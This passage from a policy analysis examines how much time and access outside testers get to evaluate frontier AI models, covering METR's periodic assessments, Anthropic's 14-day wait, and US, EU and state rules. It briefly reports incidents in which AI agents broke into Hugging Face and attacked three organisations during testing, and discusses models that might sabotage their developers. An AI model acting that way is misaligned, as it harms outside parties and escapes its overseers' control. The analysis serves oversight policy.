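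METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response. METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. If time horizons double every four months, the best models' horizons would have grown by more than 40% in those nine weeks.

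METR disclosed the concessions it made to get four competitors to take part. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing the withdrawal, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the removals highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships, which testers with standing access will need even more.

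METR says its second exercise ran from August to October 2026. The published assessment that matches those dates covers only Anthropic and looks at how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did the work of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. That comes to roughly 140 person-days. Doing the same amount of work in the 10 business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5 would have taken 14 people working full time.

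METR published the results on 5 November, a week after the work ended. Dealing with one company instead of four presumably made this faster. Anthropic did not alter the high-level conclusions, but it redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know much more about what is missing from this report than from the first, but they still can't check the reasoning.

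METR considers periodic assessments "much more promising" for misalignment than judging a single model at its release. That seems right, because the danger depends on how a company uses and monitors its agents, and most of that stays the same from one launch to the next. But nearly five months passed between the end of the first assessment and the start of the second, and in that time Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Each assessment therefore has to leave a wide margin for models that don't exist yet.

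These assessments also don't replace tests for misuse. The first was about agents inside the companies and gave no information about whether the next public model would help someone make a biological weapon. It did make a later pre-release test easier, because METR could use it as background when assessing Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a different kind of pause as an experiment. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz. The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

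The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Amodei describes it as a small first step towards a speed limit that would stop this from happening without human guidance. Lotz mentions no commitment to test the model during the wait. But 14 days include 10 business days, so if Anthropic gave outside testers the model on the first day, they could complete a test as long as METR's latest ones before Anthropic started using the model to help build its successors.

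The wait does not address several of METR's original worries. It applies only to capabilities research, so employees could still use the model for other work, and a thief could steal it on the first day. Anthropic's other announcement, that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, bears more directly on theft. The delay was mainly to secure its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment work. In 2025, METR had asked developers to secure their weights before building more powerful models.

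Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which is at least twice as long as the EU code's 20 business days. Eli Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of both waits in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). By his median estimate, if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would push it back by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. All these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice.

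### Only a test before release can stop a release

One objection to spreading testing over time is that a test run after a model's release can't prevent that release. METR largely agrees. It wrote in 2025 that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for hacking, and is probably necessary but not sufficient. It wanted more emphasis on other measures because developers had neglected them.

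When to test for a danger depends on when that danger begins. Members of the public can't misuse a model until they have access to it, so the weeks before release are late, but not too late, to test whether it helps with hacking or weapons. A model that might sabotage its own developer is dangerous from the first day of internal use, so an outside tester who starts checking for sabotage two weeks before launch may be months late.

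Tests at other times could also lead to a model being blocked. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let a government block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over individual decisions because risk assessment is so immature. Without such a law, the developer decides whether to act on any test result, including one from just before release.

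If a model runs only on the developer's machines, later tests can partly make up for what an early one missed, because the developer can still add a filter, limit access or withdraw the model. As METR points out, withdrawing the model ends misuse by outside customers, although the weights still exist and someone could steal them. Withdrawal also doesn't undo earlier misuse, so a hacker who has already found a serious software flaw with the model's help can still exploit that flaw.

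None of this works for an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't add a filter to them or take them back, and a worrying result six months later can only be a warning. Testers also have to consider, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, what the model could do after an attacker retrained it.

The case for a long test before release is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, and spreading the work out can then only mean starting earlier. For example, the developer could offer the model as a hosted service for a few months, letting outsiders test it and watching how people misuse it, before publishing the weights. Customers who want their own copy would have to wait, and competitors might publish first. Testers would also need fine-tuning access during those months, because the hosted service alone wouldn't show what people could do by retraining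 the model.

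## Can governments require enough time and access?

No law appears to require developers to give outside testers a fixed amount of time or computing before releasing a model. In Britain and the United States, government institutes test new models with developers' agreement. The EU has legal powers, but it can use them most easily once a model is on the market. Three bills in the US Congress would go further, but none has passed.

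### Testing by agreement

CAISI tests models under separate agreements with five developers. It has renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The agreements it signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release. Under them, developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), but that wording does not guarantee this deeper access.

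Neither CAISI nor the companies have published a testing period for any of the five agreements. NIST said in 2024 that the first two would give the institute access to major new models before their release, but that could mean anything from a day to three months. CAISI had a week with each of two Claude Opus models. Its agreement may have set that period, or it may just have been what Anthropic could offer at the time.

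Britain has signed memoranda with several developers. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* commits the company to deepen its work with the AI Security Institute (AISI), partly by sharing more technical information. It also covers scientific research and public services and is not legally binding, according to Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation*. AISI has a second memorandum with the company for joint research on topics such as monitoring a model's chain of thought. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, and joint publications. No testing period for this partnership is public.

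AISI therefore seems to have had no legal remedy when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it access.

### The White House's 30 days

The only limit on the length of access in American federal policy is the 30-day maximum in the June 2026 executive order. It was a compromise, since the companies had wanted only 14 days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). Because the order sets no minimum, a developer could comply by giving the government two days.

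The White House order also covers only some models. The NSA director decides which ones, based on a classified test of hacking ability, and NIST, CAISI's parent body, is only consulted. A model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking might never qualify. The finished framework also concerns hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). An official gave no details of its contents, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026), so it could contain undisclosed terms on timing.

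It is debatable how voluntary this is. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a bill requiring approval for each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The government's June restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and its request that OpenAI limit a release give their claim some support.

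A government with that much influence could probably get more than a week of testing if it asked. But informal pressure doesn't give testers a right to more time. It can also reduce testing, as when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House in September. The four-point commitment centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

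The White House first published dates for the accord on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board-level review by the same date. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could hire an auditor on time and still release two more models before receiving the first audit, without breaking its commitments.

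### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the serious risks they find. The Act doesn't say how many days testing should last, and its binding articles don't require outside testers. The code of practice calls for outside testers and gives 20 business days as an example of the time for testing.

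A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, at least until the EU has formal technical standards, but signing doesn't make the code law. If a company that has signed gave its outside testers five days without a good reason, the Commission couldn't fine it for breaking the code, but could conclude that it had failed in its duty under the Act to evaluate its model properly. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it made no commitment on how many days testers get.

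Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can do four things that no American or British institute can:

- demand documents from a developer
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, through an API or by other means, including access to source code
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

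A company can be fined just for refusing to give access for an evaluation. The Act lets the Commission set a deadline for providing access but doesn't limit how long an evaluation may last, so in principle the Commission could take as many weeks as it needed.

Draft Commission rules on these evaluations specify that access would include model weights and the infrastructure the model runs on, and would match the access that a company's own staff have. That would be far deeper than most outside testers have had, and close to the "employee-like access" that Anthropic has started giving METR voluntarily. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted the rules.

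The main weakness for pre-deployment testing is timing, because a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval. The Commission evaluates models to check compliance or investigate a risk. Companies that sign the code promise to prepare a safety report before putting a new model on the EU market, but they don't have to wait for the Commission to respond.

The fines could still influence what happens before a release. The maximum fine, 3% of yearly turnover, is about 11 days of a company's total sales. Delaying a launch by two weeks costs much less than that, since customers keep paying for the older models. A developer would therefore save money by giving testers the extra two weeks if it thought the maximum fine was likely, but might not if it thought the chance was only 5%.

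### The cases against Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission first used its new powers in October, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents that summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. The Commission's questions included whether the agents had hit anyone in the EU. The case may show how far the powers reach before a release.

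By 6 December, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether this exemption keeps the Act from applying. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

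These cases are about containment, and nobody has accused either company of giving outside testers too little time, but the argument also matters for testers. If the exemption covers everything a company does before it puts a model on the market, the Commission would have to wait until the release to ask whether a rushed test had been adequate. If its broader reading succeeds, the Commission could ask questions while the developer still had time to extend the test.

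### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model. A developer that used none can comply by reporting that. The law defines a frontier model partly by the computing used to train it (more than 10^26 operations), but sets no figure for the computing used to test one. It doesn't give testers a right of access. The state can seek penalties for violations but can't hold back a release.

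New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The version they first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on disclosure and sets no testing period.

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, but only once a year, starting in 2028. A developer that releases a flagship model every few months could release several between audits.

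A fairly small change could make disclosure laws more useful. If California required developers to report how many business days each tester had, their query quota and when they received the final checkpoint, much of what is now secret about testing would become public. Developers already know these figures, so reporting them would take almost no staff time. Some would presumably object that the dates reveal when a model was ready.

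### Three bills in Congress

All three federal bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table is based on the account by Hashim and colleagues, who mention no testing period for any of the bills.

| Bill | Who would test | Access | Can the government block a release? |
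|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | government evaluators | evaluators work inside the company and test before internal or public use | yes, by decision of the Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | independent verification organisations | terms not described | yes, and every advanced model needs approval first |
| FRONTIER Act, revised, from Representative Trahan | independent verification organisations | terms not described | yes, but with no binding federal safety standards |

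The SAFE AI Act would change testers' position the most. Evaluators who already work inside a company don't have to wait for an access window, and they could test a model before the company's own staff start to rely on it. METR has wanted that since 2025. The bill would also let CAISI enforce limits on how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop frontier models. CAISI could use this power to hold a developer back until testing had caught up, although the bill's sponsors seem to have been thinking more about automated AI research.

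Under the MONITOR Act, an unfinished test would delay the developer's launch. At present, a tester who runs out of time has to publish a weak conclusion, and the release goes ahead anyway. A developer that needed approval would have a strong reason to supply a working connection, a high quota and engineers who answer questions. For this to work, the law would have to rule out automatic approval when the regulator misses a deadline, because otherwise the developer could just wait. That provision could easily get lost in negotiations.

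The FRONTIER Act would leave more to judgement. Without binding standards, a regulator that wanted to block a model would have to argue that the model was dangerous. A low score on a short test would be poor evidence either way.

All three face obstacles. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, longer than the roughly 15 months OpenAI took to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The president's support is also uncertain, since in his June order he criticised burdensome regulation and ruled out using the order's provisions to create a mandatory licence.

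In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, FAR.AI and many other organisations in asking for mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models (ARI, 2026). They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also asked Congress to let states keep stronger rules, but didn't propose how many days testers should get.

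### Should a law contain a number?

China may come closest to setting a fixed amount of testing. It requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and the national standard for that assessment calls for a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions. But the company can run the test itself, and the questions are mostly about forbidden or harmful content. A thousand short questions would use a tiny fraction of the tokens used in one of AISI's hacking tests.

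A legislature would also struggle to update a number in a statute as fast as testers' token limits grow. It would probably be better for the law to require adequate time and computing, and for a regulator to publish the figures and revise them every few months. The Commission could do something like this through guidance, as could the new American regulator if one of the bills passed. But a regulator under political pressure could lower the figures as easily as raise them.

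### Would public bodies have enough people?

More testing time helps only if there are enough staff to use it. If each of the five developers with CAISI agreements released one major model per quarter, and CAISI put 15 people on each test (five each for hacking, biology and safeguards), one week of testing per model would take 1,500 person-days a year, or about seven full-time staff. Testing each model for 20 business days would take 6,000 person-days a year, or about 27 full-time staff.

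Even that estimate is too low, because it leaves out the months of work on tasks and tools before a test begins. It also assumes that releases come one at a time. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on the same day, so CAISI would have needed two teams of 15 at once.

Embedding evaluators would take a similar number of people. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six staff, and six at each of the five developers would make 30. That is a small number for a government, and the NSA and other agencies could lend specialists. Finding people who can do the work is the difficulty, since developers want to hire them too.

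The EU and two of the American bills would rely partly on independent experts, which would ease governments' hiring problem but not the overall shortage of testers. METR already had to pass up testing GPT-5.5 because it lacked capacity. If the Commission, a new American regulator and six companies looking for auditors all approached the same few organisations in 2027, some tests would have to wait or go to less experienced teams. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act would at least leave time to train more testers, if Congress paid for it from the start.
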